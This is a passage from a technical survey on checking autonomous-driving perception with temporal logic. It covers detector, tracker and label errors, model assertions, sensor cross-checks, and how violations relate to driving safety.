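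The quantified extension in *Spatio-Temporal Grounding of Large Language Models from Perception Streams* can follow one object across frames, which removes the need for this second step in some cases. It is mainly meant to produce training data. The matcher answered 15 types of query on labelled driving scenes, producing 27,000 examples for a language model with 3 billion parameters. Training raised the model's frame-level F1 score, which combines how many of its chosen frames are right with how many of the right frames it finds, from 48.5% to 87.5%. GPT-4.1, a much larger model from 2025, scored 84.8%. The trained model still gave exactly the right set of frames in only 64.5% of cases, while the matcher computes the answer from the definition. The pipeline cannot yet translate an English question into a SpRE automatically.

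### Scoring and searching video with temporal logic

Other recent systems keep temporal operators but drop object identity. *LogSTOP* (Khare, Okamoto et al., 2025) uses per-frame scores from detectors such as YOLO to score how well a video fits a formula in linear temporal logic, such as "a car until a pedestrian". For "always", TQTL takes the minimum of the frame scores, but LogSTOP multiplies them as if they were independent probabilities. It also averages scores over short windows so that one missed detection does not ruin the result.

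Multiplying frame scores gives longer videos lower scores, even when the detections stay confident. In the KITTI stream, the best car scores are 0.88, 0.88, 0.89, 0.92, 0.91 and 0.92. Without averaging, their product is 0.53, which just passes a threshold of 0.5. A seventh frame with a score of 0.92 would lower it to 0.49, although the car is still clearly visible. LogSTOP therefore lowers the threshold to the score a video would get if every frame scored 0.5, which is about 0.016 for six frames.

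Khare and colleagues tested LogSTOP on 7,468 pairs of a query and a short video, about half of which matched. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on matching and non-matching pairs, was 79%, at least 16% better than that of two video-language models and an earlier temporal-logic system. Replacing multiplication with minimum and maximum lowered balanced accuracy by two points. The drop was larger for ranking videos by how well they fit a query, where mean average precision fell from 0.64 to 0.52. LogSTOP's running time grows only linearly with the length of the video. Its logic cannot express "there are always two cars".

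Vision-language models, which take images and text as input, can judge statements that no detector has a class for. *NeuS-QA* (Shah, Sharan and colleagues, 2025) uses one to answer questions about long videos. A language model turns the question into a temporal formula, and a vision-language model estimates how likely each basic statement is to be true in each short window of frames. A model checker, a program that tests a model of a system against a formula, then finds the part of the video that fits the formula. Only this part goes to the model that answers the question. On questions about the order of events in LongVideoBench, a public test of video understanding, this method raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-VL from 50.4% to 60.1%.

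Liang, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *RT-NeuS*, measured the same combination again and found a smaller gain, from 55.7% to 61.6%. They also made the method faster. NeuS-QA took about 16 minutes for an hour-long video, almost all of it spent querying the vision-language model about every statement in every window. RT-NeuS queries the model about all statements at once and uses a small image model to skip irrelevant or repetitive frames. These changes cut the time to 64 seconds on one Nvidia H200 processor, and the average speed-up over all video lengths was 13-fold. However, skipped frames are never checked later, so the filter can miss the event in question.

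A model checker can also give wrong results if the formula doesn't express what the user means. Liang and colleagues give the example of a man who finds branches (*p*₁), strips their bark (*p*₂) and then uses them (*p*₃), which they write as (◇*p*₁ ∧ ◇*p*₂) U *p*₃. Under the usual definition of *until*, a video that opens with the man using the branches satisfies this formula, whatever happens later. The formula ◇(*p*₁ ∧ ◇(*p*₂ ∧ ◇*p*₃)) would require the right order.

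*Incentivizing Vision Language Models to Search for Long Video Question Answering* (2026) applies temporal logic during training. Its system, VSeek, turns questions into formal specifications and uses them to reward a model for finding the relevant parts of a video.

Searches of driving data often need to identify the road user involved in each match. *Scene Graph-based Driving Scenario Extraction for Automotive Egocentric Datasets* (2026) represents each camera frame as a graph of objects and their relations, then uses a model checker to find scenarios such as a vehicle that cuts in and brakes. It returns the scenario's start and end and the vehicle's track, so engineers can find which scenarios are rare or missing in a dataset. *RefAV* (2025) searches 1,000 driving logs without a temporal logic. A language model writes a program that filters object tracks to fit an English description.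 Vision-language models performed poorly when asked to find the scenarios directly.

### Monitoring images without a detector

*Vision-Based Runtime Monitoring under Varying Specifications using Semantic Latent Representations* (Hoxha, Schön and colleagues, 2026) describes a live monitor for formulas about the past. A network estimates safety-relevant quantities directly from camera images. To allow for errors in these estimates, the monitor uses conformal calibration, which derives a safety margin by comparing the network's predictions with known answers on separate data. The margin holds with a chosen probability as long as new data resemble the calibration data.

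In one version, the network predicts only current values, and the monitor builds up the history. In the other, the network predicts the scores of a fixed set of temporal statements, which the monitor can use to evaluate any formula in a given family without retraining. In a test with a pedestrian crossing a road, the first version gave tighter guarantees over short periods, while the second gave guarantees up to four times tighter over long ones.

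## What violations have revealed about detectors, trackers and labels

*Specifying and Evaluating Quality Metrics for Vision-based Perception Systems* (Balakrishnan, Puranic and colleagues, 2019) used TQTL to check the output of the detectors YOLO and SqueezeDet on driving videos, without ground truth. According to USC Viterbi, the detectors most often missed or misclassified objects, and they also commonly reported objects that were not there. In one video, a detector labelled a cyclist a pedestrian when the bicycle's tyre, seen from behind, looked like a thin vertical line. USC Viterbi's account includes no counts and does not identify which detector did worse.

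### Newer detectors

Both detectors are now old. SqueezeDet dates from 2016, and *Ultralytics YOLO Evolution* (2025) follows the YOLO family up to YOLO27. Most YOLO benchmarks still test individual images, according to that overview, so a newer model's better score doesn't show that its output is steadier on video.

Flicker remains a problem for detectors that process each frame separately. *Albireo* attributes it to partial occlusion, motion blur, and changes in lighting or scale. Giving the detector several adjacent frames at once helps, but in *Lightweight Multi-Frame Integration for Robust YOLO Object Detection in Videos* (2025), accuracy was highest with seven frames and fell with nine.

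A detector that receives several frames may still ignore their order. *Temporal Preservation over Processing* (2026) proposes stress tests for this, such as shuffling the frames, repeating some of them, temporarily hiding objects or lowering the resolution midway. If shuffling barely affects a detector's accuracy, the detector probably relies on information from single frames.

Software that compensates for flicker can also hide it from a monitor. When *Albireo* bridges a gap, it outputs a box where its motion model expects the object to be. This output has a box in every frame, so a monitor that checks it will pass the persistence rule even though the detector missed the object. An engineer who wants to test the detector has to apply the rule before this step.

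### Pedestrians in fog and at night

Mallick, Ghosal and colleagues (2023), in *Safety Monitoring for Pedestrian Detection in Adverse Conditions*, used TQTL to compare two detectors on the same videos, a method they call differential testing. One was an ordinary YOLO detector, and the other was IA-YOLO, which adjusts each image before YOLOv3 processes it. A small neural network uses a low-resolution copy of the image to choose settings for six filters, including defogging, contrast and sharpening.

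They cut ten short clips from dash-cam videos on YouTube, four in fog and six at night, each with a pedestrian crossing the road in front of the car. The clips had no ground truth. The rule was that a pedestrian with a score of at least 0.3 must remain a pedestrian with a score above 0.25 during the next four frames:

□*x*.∀id@*x*, ((C(*x*, id) = pedestrian ∧ P(*x*, id) ≥ 0.3) → □*y*.((*x* ≤ *y* ∧ *y* ≤ *x* + 4) → (C(*y*, id) = pedestrian ∧ P(*y*, id) > 0.25)))

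The table gives the quality value of this formula for each clip.

| Condition | Ordinary YOLO | IA-YOLO |
|---|---|---|
| Fog | −0.25 | 0.31 |
| Fog | −0.25 | 0.36 |
| Fog | −0.25 | 0.29 |
| Fog | −0.25 | 0.51 |
| Night | 0.28 | 0.54 |
| Night | 0.10 | 0.22 |
| Night | −0.25 | 0.22 |
| Night | 0.07 | 0.30 |
| Night | 0.29 | 0.58 |
| Night | −0.25 | 0.18 |

Ordinary YOLO violates the rule in all four fog clips and two of the six night clips. IA-YOLO satisfies it in all ten and has a higher value than YOLO in each. Mallick and colleagues mention cases in which IA-YOLO failed to detect a pedestrian with enough confidence in one of several consecutive frames, but none of its values in the table is negative.

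All six violations have the same value, −0.25. The TQTL definitions give a missing pedestrian a value of −∞, but the monitor probably gave missed pedestrians a score of 0, which is 0.25 below the threshold. The value therefore indicates that YOLO lost the pedestrian at least once, but not whether the gap lasted one frame or the rest of the clip.

Positive values are easy to interpret only above 0.3. A value of 0.58 means that no pedestrian's score fell below 0.83. A value of 0.22 can mean either that no score fell below 0.47 or that a faint detection scored 0.08, too low to trigger the rule. Detectors usually discard detections that faint, so the first explanation is more likely. Five of IA-YOLO's ten values are above 0.3.

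Both detectors were tested on the same clips with the same rule, so neither the fog nor a badly written formula can explain why one passes and the other fails. The result could still depend on how each object got its ID, since the formula follows pedestrians by ID and Mallick and colleagues do not name a tracker. IA-YOLO might also give higher scores in general, including to wrong detections. If it steadily reported a lamp post as a pedestrian, it would satisfy the rule, and the mistake could be found only by comparing its detections with ground truth.

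### Labels in KITTI and nuScenes

A monitor can check human labels in the same way as a detector's output. Hekmatnejad and colleagues checked the labels of KITTI's tracking benchmark, which describe how much of each object is hidden, against their rule that an object may vanish in mid-image only behind another object. They found inconsistent "largely occluded" labels in 17 of the 21 sequences, all except 0013, 0016, 0017 and 0018.

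Checking the 390 images of sequence 0008 took less than two seconds and turned up three frames:

| Car | Labelled "partly occluded" | Labelled "largely occluded" |
|---|---|---|
| ID 4 | frame 10 | frame 11 |
| ID 5 | frame 14 | frame 15 |
| ID 16 | frame 260 | frame 261 |

Human labels have no confidence scores, and Hekmatnejad and colleagues do not explain how they adapted the formula to them. They probably treated a car labeled "largely occluded" as having disappeared, in which case the formula required another object's box to overlap the car's.

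If so, some of the violations may not be labelling errors. KITTI's annotators drew boxes around vehicles and people but not around trees or walls. A car behind a tree can be correctly labelled "largely occluded" and still violate the formula, because the tree has no box. Hekmatnejad and colleagues show images of the three cars in sequence 0008, but they don't report how many labels are inconsistent in the other 16 sequences. Since 17 is the number of sequences with at least one violation, the share of wrong labels in KITTI could be small.

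In their two nuScenes scenes, Hekmatnejad and colleagues also check annotations rather than the output of a detector under test. The missed car is visible in the camera image, so that violation exposed a gap in the lidar data that carried over into the labels.

According to Kang, Raghavan and colleagues (2020), in *Model Assertions for Monitoring and Improving ML Models*, nuScenes provides only two samples per second, too few for rules against flickering. A car at 50 km/h covers about 7 metres between samples, so it can come into view without having been visible in the previous one. A rule that every car must have been present in the previous sample would then flag a correct label.

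Hekmatnejad and colleagues report no violation in the other scene, where a hidden car keeps an empty box.

### Five causes of a violation

A violation shows that the data do not satisfy the formula, but not why. The cause may lie in the detector, the tracker, the labels, the scene, the formula itself or several of these at once.

| Cause | Example | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| Detector | The cyclist in the KITTI stream becomes a pedestrian in frame 2, although the box hardly moves. | Compare the images or labels for both frames. |
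| Tracker | ID 3 jumps from one person to another. | Match objects by their boxes instead of their IDs. |
| Label | An annotator marks a car as "largely occluded" although nothing hides it. | Ask another person to label the frame. |
| Scene | A pedestrian steps out from behind a van, and the detector recognises them at once. | Look at the video or at data from another sensor. |
| Requirement | The 10% overlap formula checks pedestrians, although the English version mentions only cars. | Run the formula on short streams with a known answer. |

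ID 3 in the KITTI stream shows how a tracking error can look like a detector error. People assigned these IDs by hand, but a tracker can make the same mistake. The next table applies the persistence rule (a new object must stay for two more frames) to the four objects in frame 0, first with the assigned IDs and then with one ID per object.

| Object in frame 0 | Assigned IDs | Corrected IDs |
|---|---|---|
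| Car on the left (ID 1) | satisfied | satisfied |
| Cyclist (ID 2) | satisfied | satisfied |
| Narrow pedestrian box on the rider (ID 3) | satisfied | violated |
| Person on the right (ID 4) | violated | satisfied |

SqueezeDet detected the person on the right in both frame 0 and frame 1, but the assigned ID changed from 4 to 3. The person's boxes in the two frames have an IoU of 0.68. Judging by the IDs alone, the person seems to vanish after frame 0, as if SqueezeDet had missed a pedestrian.

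The same mix-up hides a real disappearance. The narrow box on the rider has ID 3 in frame 0 and is missing from frames 1 and 2, but the rule passes because the tracker gives that ID to the person on the right. Correcting the IDs reverses both results. Either way, there is one violation among these four objects, so an engineer who only counts violations would not notice the tracking error.

The narrow box was probably a second detection of the rider, so SqueezeDet was wrong to report it in frame 0 and right to leave it out of frame 1. The corrected violation does not mean that SqueezeDet missed someone, either.

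Some of this diagnosis can be automated. *Monitoring of Perception Systems* (2022) represents tests and the components they depend on as a graph, and uses the pattern of passed and failed tests to infer which component is at fault. A TQTL formula can serve as one of these tests. Linking the graphs for several moments in time improved fault identification only slightly.

### How often a violation is a real error

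Several studies have checked what share of violations are real errors. The first study by Kang and colleagues did so for *model assertions*, short programs that check a model's inputs and outputs and flag likely errors. Several of these assertions resemble the sanity conditions for object detectors. The *flicker* assertion flags objects that disappear and reappear quickly, and *appear* flags objects that show up only briefly. The *multibox* assertion flags three vehicles that overlap heavily, and *agree* flags camera and lidar detections that don't match.

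The video experiments ran an SSD detector, trained on still images, on night-time footage from a street camera. The *agree* assertion was tested on nuScenes. For each assertion, 50 random violations were checked by hand to see whether the model's output was wrong.

| Assertion | Model errors | Errors by the model or in the IDs |
|---|---|---|
| *flicker* | 96% | 100% |
| *appear* | 88% | 100% |
| *multibox* | 100% | not applicable |
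| *agree* | 98% | not applicable |

Every *flicker* and *appear* violation in the sample came from an error, but not always the detector's. In 2 of the 50 *flicker* cases and 6 of the 50 *appear* cases, the detector was right and the program that assigned the IDs was wrong. Because the samples are small, the 44 detector errors among the 50 *appear* cases are compatible with a true share of about 76% to 94%. Footage from a fixed street camera is also easier to check than video from a moving car, where objects often enter and leave the picture.

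Detectors can make these errors with high confidence. The ten most confident errors that the video assertions caught had scores at or above the 94th percentile of all boxes. An engineer who reviewed only low-confidence detections would have missed them.

Training on corrected violations also improved the detector, which is further evidence that many of them were real errors. Kang and colleagues automatically corrected the output and retrained SSD on 1,000 frames, 750 of which had violated the *flicker* assertion. On video from another day, mean average precision rose from 34.4% to 49.9% without new human labels. In a separate experiment, they used the assertions to choose which frames people should label. The detector reached a mean average precision of 62% with 40% fewer labels than with random selection.

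In *Failing to Learn*, Ramanagopal, Anderson and colleagues (2017) checked gaps in detector output against ground truth. A tracker predicted each car's position in the next frame, and if no detection overlapped the predicted box by at least 50%, they treated the gap as a possible missed car. This resembles the persistence rule, except that the tracker also supplies the expected position.

The experiments ran three detectors, all trained on synthetic images, on KITTI and on 92 sequences from a video game. The table gives the average precision of the alarms, first when every gap counts as a missed car and then after a classifier ranks the gaps. Without a ranking, average precision is roughly the share of gaps that are real misses.

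| Detector | KITTI, all gaps | Game, all gaps | KITTI, ranked | Game, ranked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSD | 0.65 | 0.44 | 0.87 | 0.77 |
| Faster R-CNN | 0.71 | 0.50 | 0.92 | 0.85 |
| RRC | 0.87 | 0.67 | 0.94 | 0.86 |

With SSD on the game data, fewer than half of the gaps were real misses. Ramanagopal and colleagues attribute many false alarms to the tracker, which sometimes kept two tracks for one car or drew a box that was too loose. A phantom detection may also cause a false alarm, because the tracker then predicts a car that was never there.

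The classifier helps to separate these cases using the size, position and confidence of the predicted box, and the number and confidence of nearby detections and tracks. It learned only from synthetic data but also improved the results on KITTI. Engineers could rank violations of a temporal formula in the same way and review the most likely errors first.

These studies measure how many alarms are correct, not how many errors the alarms catch. A gap between frames can reveal a missed car only if the detector found that car in an earlier frame.

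### Finding missing labels

A rule's usefulness also depends on the kind of error an engineer is looking for. In a follow-up study, *Finding Label and Model Errors in Perception Data With Learned Observation Assertions*, Kang, Arechiga and colleagues (2022) searched for objects that human annotators had missed completely. They ran a lidar detector on recordings labelled by commercial companies and looked for objects that the detector followed over time but that had no human label.

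They compared a hand-written consistency assertion from the first study with Fixy, a system that learns from existing labels what normal objects look like. They then checked the ten highest-ranked candidates by hand, or all of them if there were fewer than ten. The table shows what share of these were missing labels in the public Lyft Level 5 dataset and in a company's own recordings.

| Method | Lyft | Company recordings |
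|---|---|---|
| Assertion, random order | 32% | 49% |
| Assertion, most confident detections first | 39% | 71% |
| Fixy | 69% | 76% |

In the first study, at least 88% of the violations of each assertion were real model errors. Here, only about a third of the assertion's candidates on the Lyft data were missing labels. Many of the others were probably false detections, which are model errors, so the two results are consistent. When a detector and a label disagree, either may be wrong. The assertion did better on the company's recordings, where the detector was trained on labels that experts had already checked.

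Missing labels were common. Kang and colleagues found errors in 32 of the 46 Lyft scenes they examined, including unlabelled cars within 20 metres of the vehicle. To estimate how many errors Fixy overlooks, they exhaustively searched one 15-second scene from the company's recordings and found 24 unlabelled objects, 18 of which Fixy had found. One of the 18 was a motorcycle that was visible for less than a second between other vehicles and that the company's own audit had missed.

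### Errors that violate nothing

A detector that makes the same mistake in every frame can satisfy every consistency rule. In the KITTI stream, ID 2 is probably a cyclist, and SqueezeDet labels it a pedestrian in two of the six frames. If SqueezeDet had labeled it a pedestrian in all six, the label would have been wrong three times as often, but ID 2 would have satisfied the class rule.

Automatic corrections can turn an intermittent labeling error into a consistent one. By default, the software from Kang and colleagues' first study replaces an inconsistent class with the object's most common class. This works for ID 2, where four of the six labels are "cyclist". If four had been "pedestrian", the same correction would have replaced the two correct labels, and the class rule would no longer detect the error.

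Human annotators also make consistent mistakes. In the first study, Kang and colleagues bought labels for 1,000 random frames of the street video from the labelling company Scale AI, checked all 469 boxes and found 32 with the wrong class. An assertion that an object must have the same class in every frame caught only 4 of them. An annotator who mistakes a truck for a car in one frame is likely to do so again in the next. The assertion is also less useful on random frames, because some objects may appear in only one of them.

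In the follow-up study, Kang and colleagues found a similar pattern for missing labels. They found only one case in both datasets where an annotator had labelled an object in some frames but skipped it in another. The other missing labels belonged to objects that no one had labelled at all. A temporal rule that checks only the labels cannot find such objects, so Kang and colleagues had to compare the labels with the detector's output.

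Fixy can also find consistent errors by checking whether an object is plausible. It learns from existing labels how common each box volume and speed is for each class. Kang and colleagues give the example of a truck that the annotators missed. A detector reports it in two frames with volumes of 44.8 and 45.9 cubic metres and a speed of 2 metres per second. If the learned probabilities are 0.37, 0.39 and 0.21, the truck's score is the average of their logarithms:

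(ln 0.37 + ln 0.39 + ln 0.21) / 3 = −1.17

An object with a high score looks real, so if it has no human label, the label is probably missing. To find detector errors, Fixy reverses the ranking so that implausible objects come first.

Kang and colleagues tested this on five Lyft scenes after removing all errors that *flicker*, *appear* and *multibox* had already found. On average, 82% of Fixy's ten highest-ranked candidates were real detector errors, compared with 42% when checking detections with scores near the confidence threshold. Many of the errors had no gaps and lasted more than two frames, so they violated neither *flicker* nor *appear*. Some had confidence scores as high as 95%. In one of them, the boxes for a truck overlapped from frame to frame, as a smooth trajectory requires, but in an unlikely way.

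Fixy depends on the labels it learns from, which may contain errors. It also assumes that volume and speed are independent. A mistake with a plausible size and speed, such as a slow cyclist labeled as a pedestrian, may still look normal.

Comparing two sensors at the same moment can also reveal consistent errors. The *agree* assertion compares camera and lidar, and 49 of the 50 violations that Kang and colleagues checked were real errors. Ramanagopal and colleagues compared the left and right images of a stereo camera, and on KITTI the average precision of the resulting alarms was 0.54 to 0.81 before ranking and 0.77 to 0.88 afterwards. Two cameras side by side have almost the same view, so a detector may miss the same object in both images. Lidar and cameras differ more in why they fail, but comparing them still can't reveal an object that both miss.

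## When a perception violation matters for driving safety

A real detector error can violate a specification without affecting how the car drives. Suppose a detector loses a parked car 60 metres away and a pedestrian crossing the road 10 metres ahead, each for one frame. The monitor returns "false" in both cases because both gaps violate the rule that objects must not vanish in mid-image, but only losing the pedestrian is likely to affect when the car brakes.

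Standard detector scores include objects that are neither close nor on a collision course. *Evaluating Object (mis)Detection from a Safety and Reliability Perspective* (2022) shows that a detector's score can change a lot when these objects are left out. *A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems* (2025) combines detection quality, collision risk and the time needed to detect the object in a single number.

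Even an error about a relevant object rarely causes an accident by itself. *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections and their Effect on Safety* (2025) simulates accidents in which perception and the driving policy fail on the same hazard. One experiment assumes that the driving policy fails on one hazard in a million when perception works and one in a thousand when it does not. At these rates, perception failures would cause half of all accidents if they affected about one hazard in a thousand.

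### Adding distance, class and lane conditions

An engineer can make a rule apply only where a violation is likely to matter. Let D(id) be an object's distance from the car in metres, and let L(id) be true if the object is in the car's lane or next to it. A rule for nearby pedestrians is then

□∀id₁@*x*.((C(id₁) = pedestrian ∧ D(id₁) ≤ 20 ∧ L(id₁)) → ○ʷ∃id₂.(id₂ = id₁))

The crossing pedestrian still violates this rule, but the parked car does not. The extra conditions add little checking time because they all concern id₁ and need no further object variable. A condition such as "no vehicle stands between the car and the pedestrian" needs another variable, which multiplies the worst-case checking time by the number of objects in a frame.

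The larger drawback is the added assumptions. D needs lidar, radar or an estimate of depth, and L needs a map or a lane detector. Any of these can be wrong. With only a camera, the engineer could use box height as a rough measure of distance. In the KITTI stream, the person on the right is 196, 194, 225 and 214 pixels high in frames 0 to 3. If "near" means at least 200 pixels, the rule applies only in frames 2 and 3. Much of that change is probably noise, since the height falls again in frame 3.

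A rule's conditions can also keep it from applying when it matters most. Uber's software never classified the woman in the Tempe crash as a pedestrian, so a rule about pedestrians would not have applied to her. A rule limited to objects the software expected in the SUV's lane would have applied only in the last 1.5 seconds before impact. Widening the conditions to all classes and neighbouring lanes would fix this, but would also bring back many of the irrelevant violations.

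### From detection rates to the probability of a safe stop

Badithela, Wongpiromsarn and Murray, in *Evaluation Metrics of Object Detection for Quantitative System-Level Analysis* (2023), write the temporal formula about the whole car instead of the detector. In their example, a car approaches a crosswalk along a road divided into cells. The crosswalk is cell *k*, *c* is the car's cell and *v* is its speed. The car has three requirements:

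- If a pedestrian is waiting, the car must stand still in the cell before the crosswalk: □(*ped* → (*c* = *k* − 1 → *v* = 0)).
- If nobody is waiting, it must not stop there: □(¬*ped* → ¬(*c* = *k* − 1 ∧ *v* = 0)).
- It must never stop in an earlier cell.

A car that jumps over cell *k* − 1 between two time steps also satisfies the formula for a waiting pedestrian, so the model of the car's movement has to rule out such jumps.

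The method calculates how likely the car is to meet all three requirements, given the detector's errors:

1. Run the detector on labelled images and sort the objects into distance bands of 10 metres. For each band, count how often the detector reports each class for each true class. The resulting table is a confusion matrix.
2. Divide each count by the total for its true class, which gives the probability of each report.
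3. For every position and speed of the car, work out what the controller would do after each possible report. If several reports lead to the same next position and speed, add their probabilities.
4. Combine these probabilities into a Markov chain, a model in which the next state depends only on the current one. A model checker then calculates the probability that the formula holds.

Badithela and colleagues ran the YOLOv3 detector on 85 nuScenes scenes. These are the counts for objects within 10 metres:

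| Detector's report | Pedestrian | Other object | Nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian | 31 | 0 | 0 |
| Other object | 0 | 165 | 0 |
| Nothing | 121 | 665 | 2,722 |

YOLOv3 detected 31 of the 152 pedestrians (20%). At a maximum speed of 1, the lowest in the example, the car met its requirements with a probability of about 20%. This probability fell at higher maximum speeds because the car could not make up for a missed detection in time. In a separate test with randomly generated matrices, the probability came close to 1 once the detector found more than 99% of pedestrians. YOLOv3 was trained on a different image dataset, so its low figures are weak evidence of how the best detectors would perform.

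The last column has no errors because Badithela and colleagues left out detections that matched no labelled object. With this matrix, the car can never stop for a pedestrian who isn't there. *Evaluating Perception for System-Level Task Requirements*, a later chapter from Badithela's thesis, includes such detections. It tests PointPillars, a lidar detector, on 6,019 nuScenes scans. The counts give the following detection rates:

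| Distance (m) | Pedestrians found | Vehicles and other obstacles found |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 10 | 64% | 90% |
| 11 to 20 | 66% | 86% |
| 21 to 30 | 62% | 77% |
| 31 to 40 | 60% | 69% |

A car that stops for one pedestrian would also stop for five, so it doesn't need to detect all five. Badithela and colleagues therefore also build matrices for statements such as "there is a pedestrian in this distance band". But lidar covers the full circle around the car, so a pedestrian detected behind the car would make this statement true even if the detector missed one in front. The thesis therefore divides each band into patches about as wide as a car. Within 10 metres, the detector correctly reported 72% of the bands that contained only pedestrians and 65% of the patches that did.

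Detecting more pedestrians does not always improve the whole system. A detector that reports a pedestrian at every crosswalk would miss nobody, but it would make the car violate the requirement not to stop at empty crosswalks.

The calculation can also be reversed to find the detection rate that a safety target requires. In the thesis's example, the car must stop correctly with a probability of at least 0.99 × (1 − 0.1*d*), where *d* is its distance from the crosswalk, between 1 and 10 units. For the chosen controller, this requires a pedestrian detection rate of at least 1.02 − 0.063*d*, and never less than 0.6. The detector must therefore find about 96% of pedestrians at a distance of 1 and about 71% at a distance of 5. The target is only an illustration, since it lets the car fail about half the time at a distance of 5.

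A confusion matrix doesn't record the order of errors. Suppose detector A always finds 80% of pedestrians and never finds the rest, while detector B finds every pedestrian in a random 80% of steps. Both have the same matrix. If the car needs a detection in each of five steps to stop in time, it stops for 80% of pedestrians with A and 33% with B. If a tracker remembers the pedestrian, so one detection in the five steps is enough, the car stops for 80% with A and 99.97% with B. Badithela and colleagues' method treats each step as a new random draw, as with B, and uses no tracker. A temporal formula can reveal B's flicker but not the pedestrians A never finds.

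The example also assumes that nothing but the car moves and that the detector locates objects perfectly.

### Does TQTL need labelled objects?

Badithela and colleagues object that TQTL users have to label the critical objects in each scenario before they can write a requirement. Sanity conditions, such as the rule Mallick and colleagues checked on unlabelled clips, do not require this labelling.

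The objection holds for requirements such as "the detector must find the pedestrian at the crosswalk", because TQTL cannot refer to a pedestrian whom the detector never reports. It also partly holds for safety relevance. Distance and lane conditions can replace a person's judgement about which objects are critical, but only for objects the detector has found at least once.

Confusion matrices need labels too, for every object in the test images.

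### Comparing sensors instead of frames

The *agree* assertion compares only camera and lidar. In *Monitoring of Perception Systems*, Antonante, Nilsen and Carlone compare four outputs of Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving software, in a simulator. Apollo detects obstacles separately with camera, lidar and radar, then fuses the results into one list. The four outputs form six pairs. For each pair, the monitor runs three tests in the area that both sources cover:

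- Do they report the same number of obstacles?
- Are matching obstacles less than 2.5 metres apart?
- Do matching obstacles have the same class?

When a test fails, at least one of the two sources is probably wrong, but the test alone doesn't identify which. If the camera disagrees with both lidar and radar while those two agree, the camera is probably wrong. A diagnostic graph links tests to faults. The best overall algorithm for inferring faults from this graph uses a factor graph, a probabilistic model that allows for wrong test results. The table shows how often each method was right about whether a particular fault was present.

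| Method | All faults | Faults in outputs | Faults in components |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factor graph | 93.3% | 96.7% | 83.0% |
| Blame the less reliable source in a failed test | 92.4% | 94.7% | 85.6% |
| Blame both sources in a failed test | 84.9% | 89.1% | 72.1% |

These figures also count faults that a method correctly reported as absent. The factor graph found only 67% of the faults that were present, and 85% of the faults it reported were real. Blaming both sources was more accurate than the factor graph at detecting whether anything was wrong (89% against 77%).

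The number of simultaneous faults the graph can identify with certainty depends on how reliable the tests are. The limit is five if the tests are perfectly reliable, and three if a test can miss a problem when both sources are wrong. If a test can miss any fault, there is no guarantee.

In one simulated drive, a deer crossed the road. The radar detected it but the camera did not, so the monitor raised an alarm 7.19 seconds before the collision. The car was travelling at 8.43 metres per second and could have stopped in 1.4 seconds. The deer then left the radar's field of view and entered the lidar's. The camera and lidar both missed it, so their outputs matched and the alarm stopped until the radar detected the deer again. A temporal formula could detect this kind of miss by requiring that an object reported by one sensor stay in at least one sensor's output until it has left every sensor's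 field of view.

The next table compares formulas that check only the camera's output with tests that compare the camera with lidar or radar.

| Error | Temporal formula | Sensor comparison |
|---|---|---|
| The camera never detects a deer that the radar sees | missed | caught |
| Camera and lidar lose the same pedestrian in the same frame | caught | missed |
| A tracker swaps the IDs of two people standing apart | caught by the trajectory rule | missed, because the tests match obstacles by position |
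| The camera calls a cyclist a pedestrian in every frame | missed | caught if the other sensor reports the right class |
| No sensor ever detects an object | missed | missed |

Comparisons work best when the sources are independent. According to *A Counterfactual Reasoning Framework for Fault Diagnosis in Robot Perception Systems* (2025), faults early in a perception pipeline spread to later stages. The camera output and the fused list can therefore agree because they share the same mistake, so their agreement is only weak evidence that they are correct.

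A roadside camera or another vehicle could serve as an additional source. It might detect a pedestrian whom a parked truck hides from all of the car's own sensors. The mismatch would then reveal a danger even though the car's perception system made no error, so the monitor would have to treat it differently from a fault. The sources would also need common map coordinates and synchronized clocks. If their clocks differ by 0.1 seconds, a vehicle at 50 km/h appears 1.4 metres from its true position, which is more than half of the 2.5 metres that Apollo's monitor tolerates.

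### What a vehicle can do with an alarm

An alarm has to come early enough for the car to warn a human operator, slow down, stop, or rely on another sensor. *Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) says that monitors should act before the safety margin runs out and allow for delays in sensing, computing and braking. At 50 km/h, a car that brakes at 6 metres per second squared needs 16 metres to stop, plus the distance it covers during these delays.

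Braking after every violation would make the car unusable. With ten objects in view at 25 frames per second, a monitor checks a single-object rule 900,000 times an hour. If one check in 100,000 raised a false alarm, the car would brake unnecessarily nine times an hour. Sudden braking can also cause a rear-end collision. Uber's one-second braking delay was a response to false alarms.

Antonante, Veer and colleagues (2023), in *Task-Aware Risk Estimation of Perception Failures for Autonomous Vehicles*, address this problem by asking how much an error raises the risk of the car's planned path. Their method has three steps:

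1. A monitor detects a perception failure.
2. A program constructs an alternative scene that could be the true one. If the cyclist disappears in frame 4 of the KITTI stream, for example, the alternative scene could keep the cyclist at the position from frame 3.
3. A prediction model generates possible futures for both scenes and measures how dangerous each one is for the planned path, for example by the time left until a collision. The system raises an alarm if the alternative scene is much more dangerous than the perceived one.

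A temporal formula could provide the first step, and the comparison would distinguish the crossing pedestrian from the distant parked car. It can also distinguish danger added by a perception error from danger with other causes. If another car cuts in while the system underestimates a distant cyclist's speed, the situation is dangerous, but the error adds little to the danger, so the method raises no alarm.

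Antonante and colleagues tested this on 100 simulated scenarios with artificial perception failures, including a crossing pedestrian whose detection flickers. Their method's F1 score for predicting collisions was twice that of the best alternative, and its alarm came 4.72 seconds before the collision on average. Several false alarms were for vehicles that came close to the car but did not hit it. Each risk estimate took 0.29 seconds on average, during which a car at 50 km/h travels 4 metres.

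However, the test assumed that the monitor had already identified the failure correctly, which is the hardest part. Antonante and colleagues built the alternative scenes by adding small errors to the true positions and speeds. Their statistical guarantee also doesn't cover their best result, which uses the 99th percentile of the perceived scene as the danger threshold. With 1,000 samples, the guarantee allows an error of 3.9 percentage points, which takes the percentile past 100. Under the printed formula, the system would never raise an alarm at this setting, so the code probably handles the case differently. The guarantee would need about 15,000 samples to cover this setting.

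Datasets can also make a monitor look better than it is. *Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving* (2026) points out that the car's own motion is unusually informative on nuScenes. The planner AD-MLP uses only this motion, with no camera or lidar data, and does about as well there as other planners. A monitor that predicts planning failures on nuScenes may therefore have learned mostly from the car's speed, so researchers should compare it with a monitor that uses only the car's motion and planned path.

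The deer and flickering-pedestrian results come from simulators, so they do not show how often a car on public roads would brake unnecessarily.

### What ISO 21448 asks for

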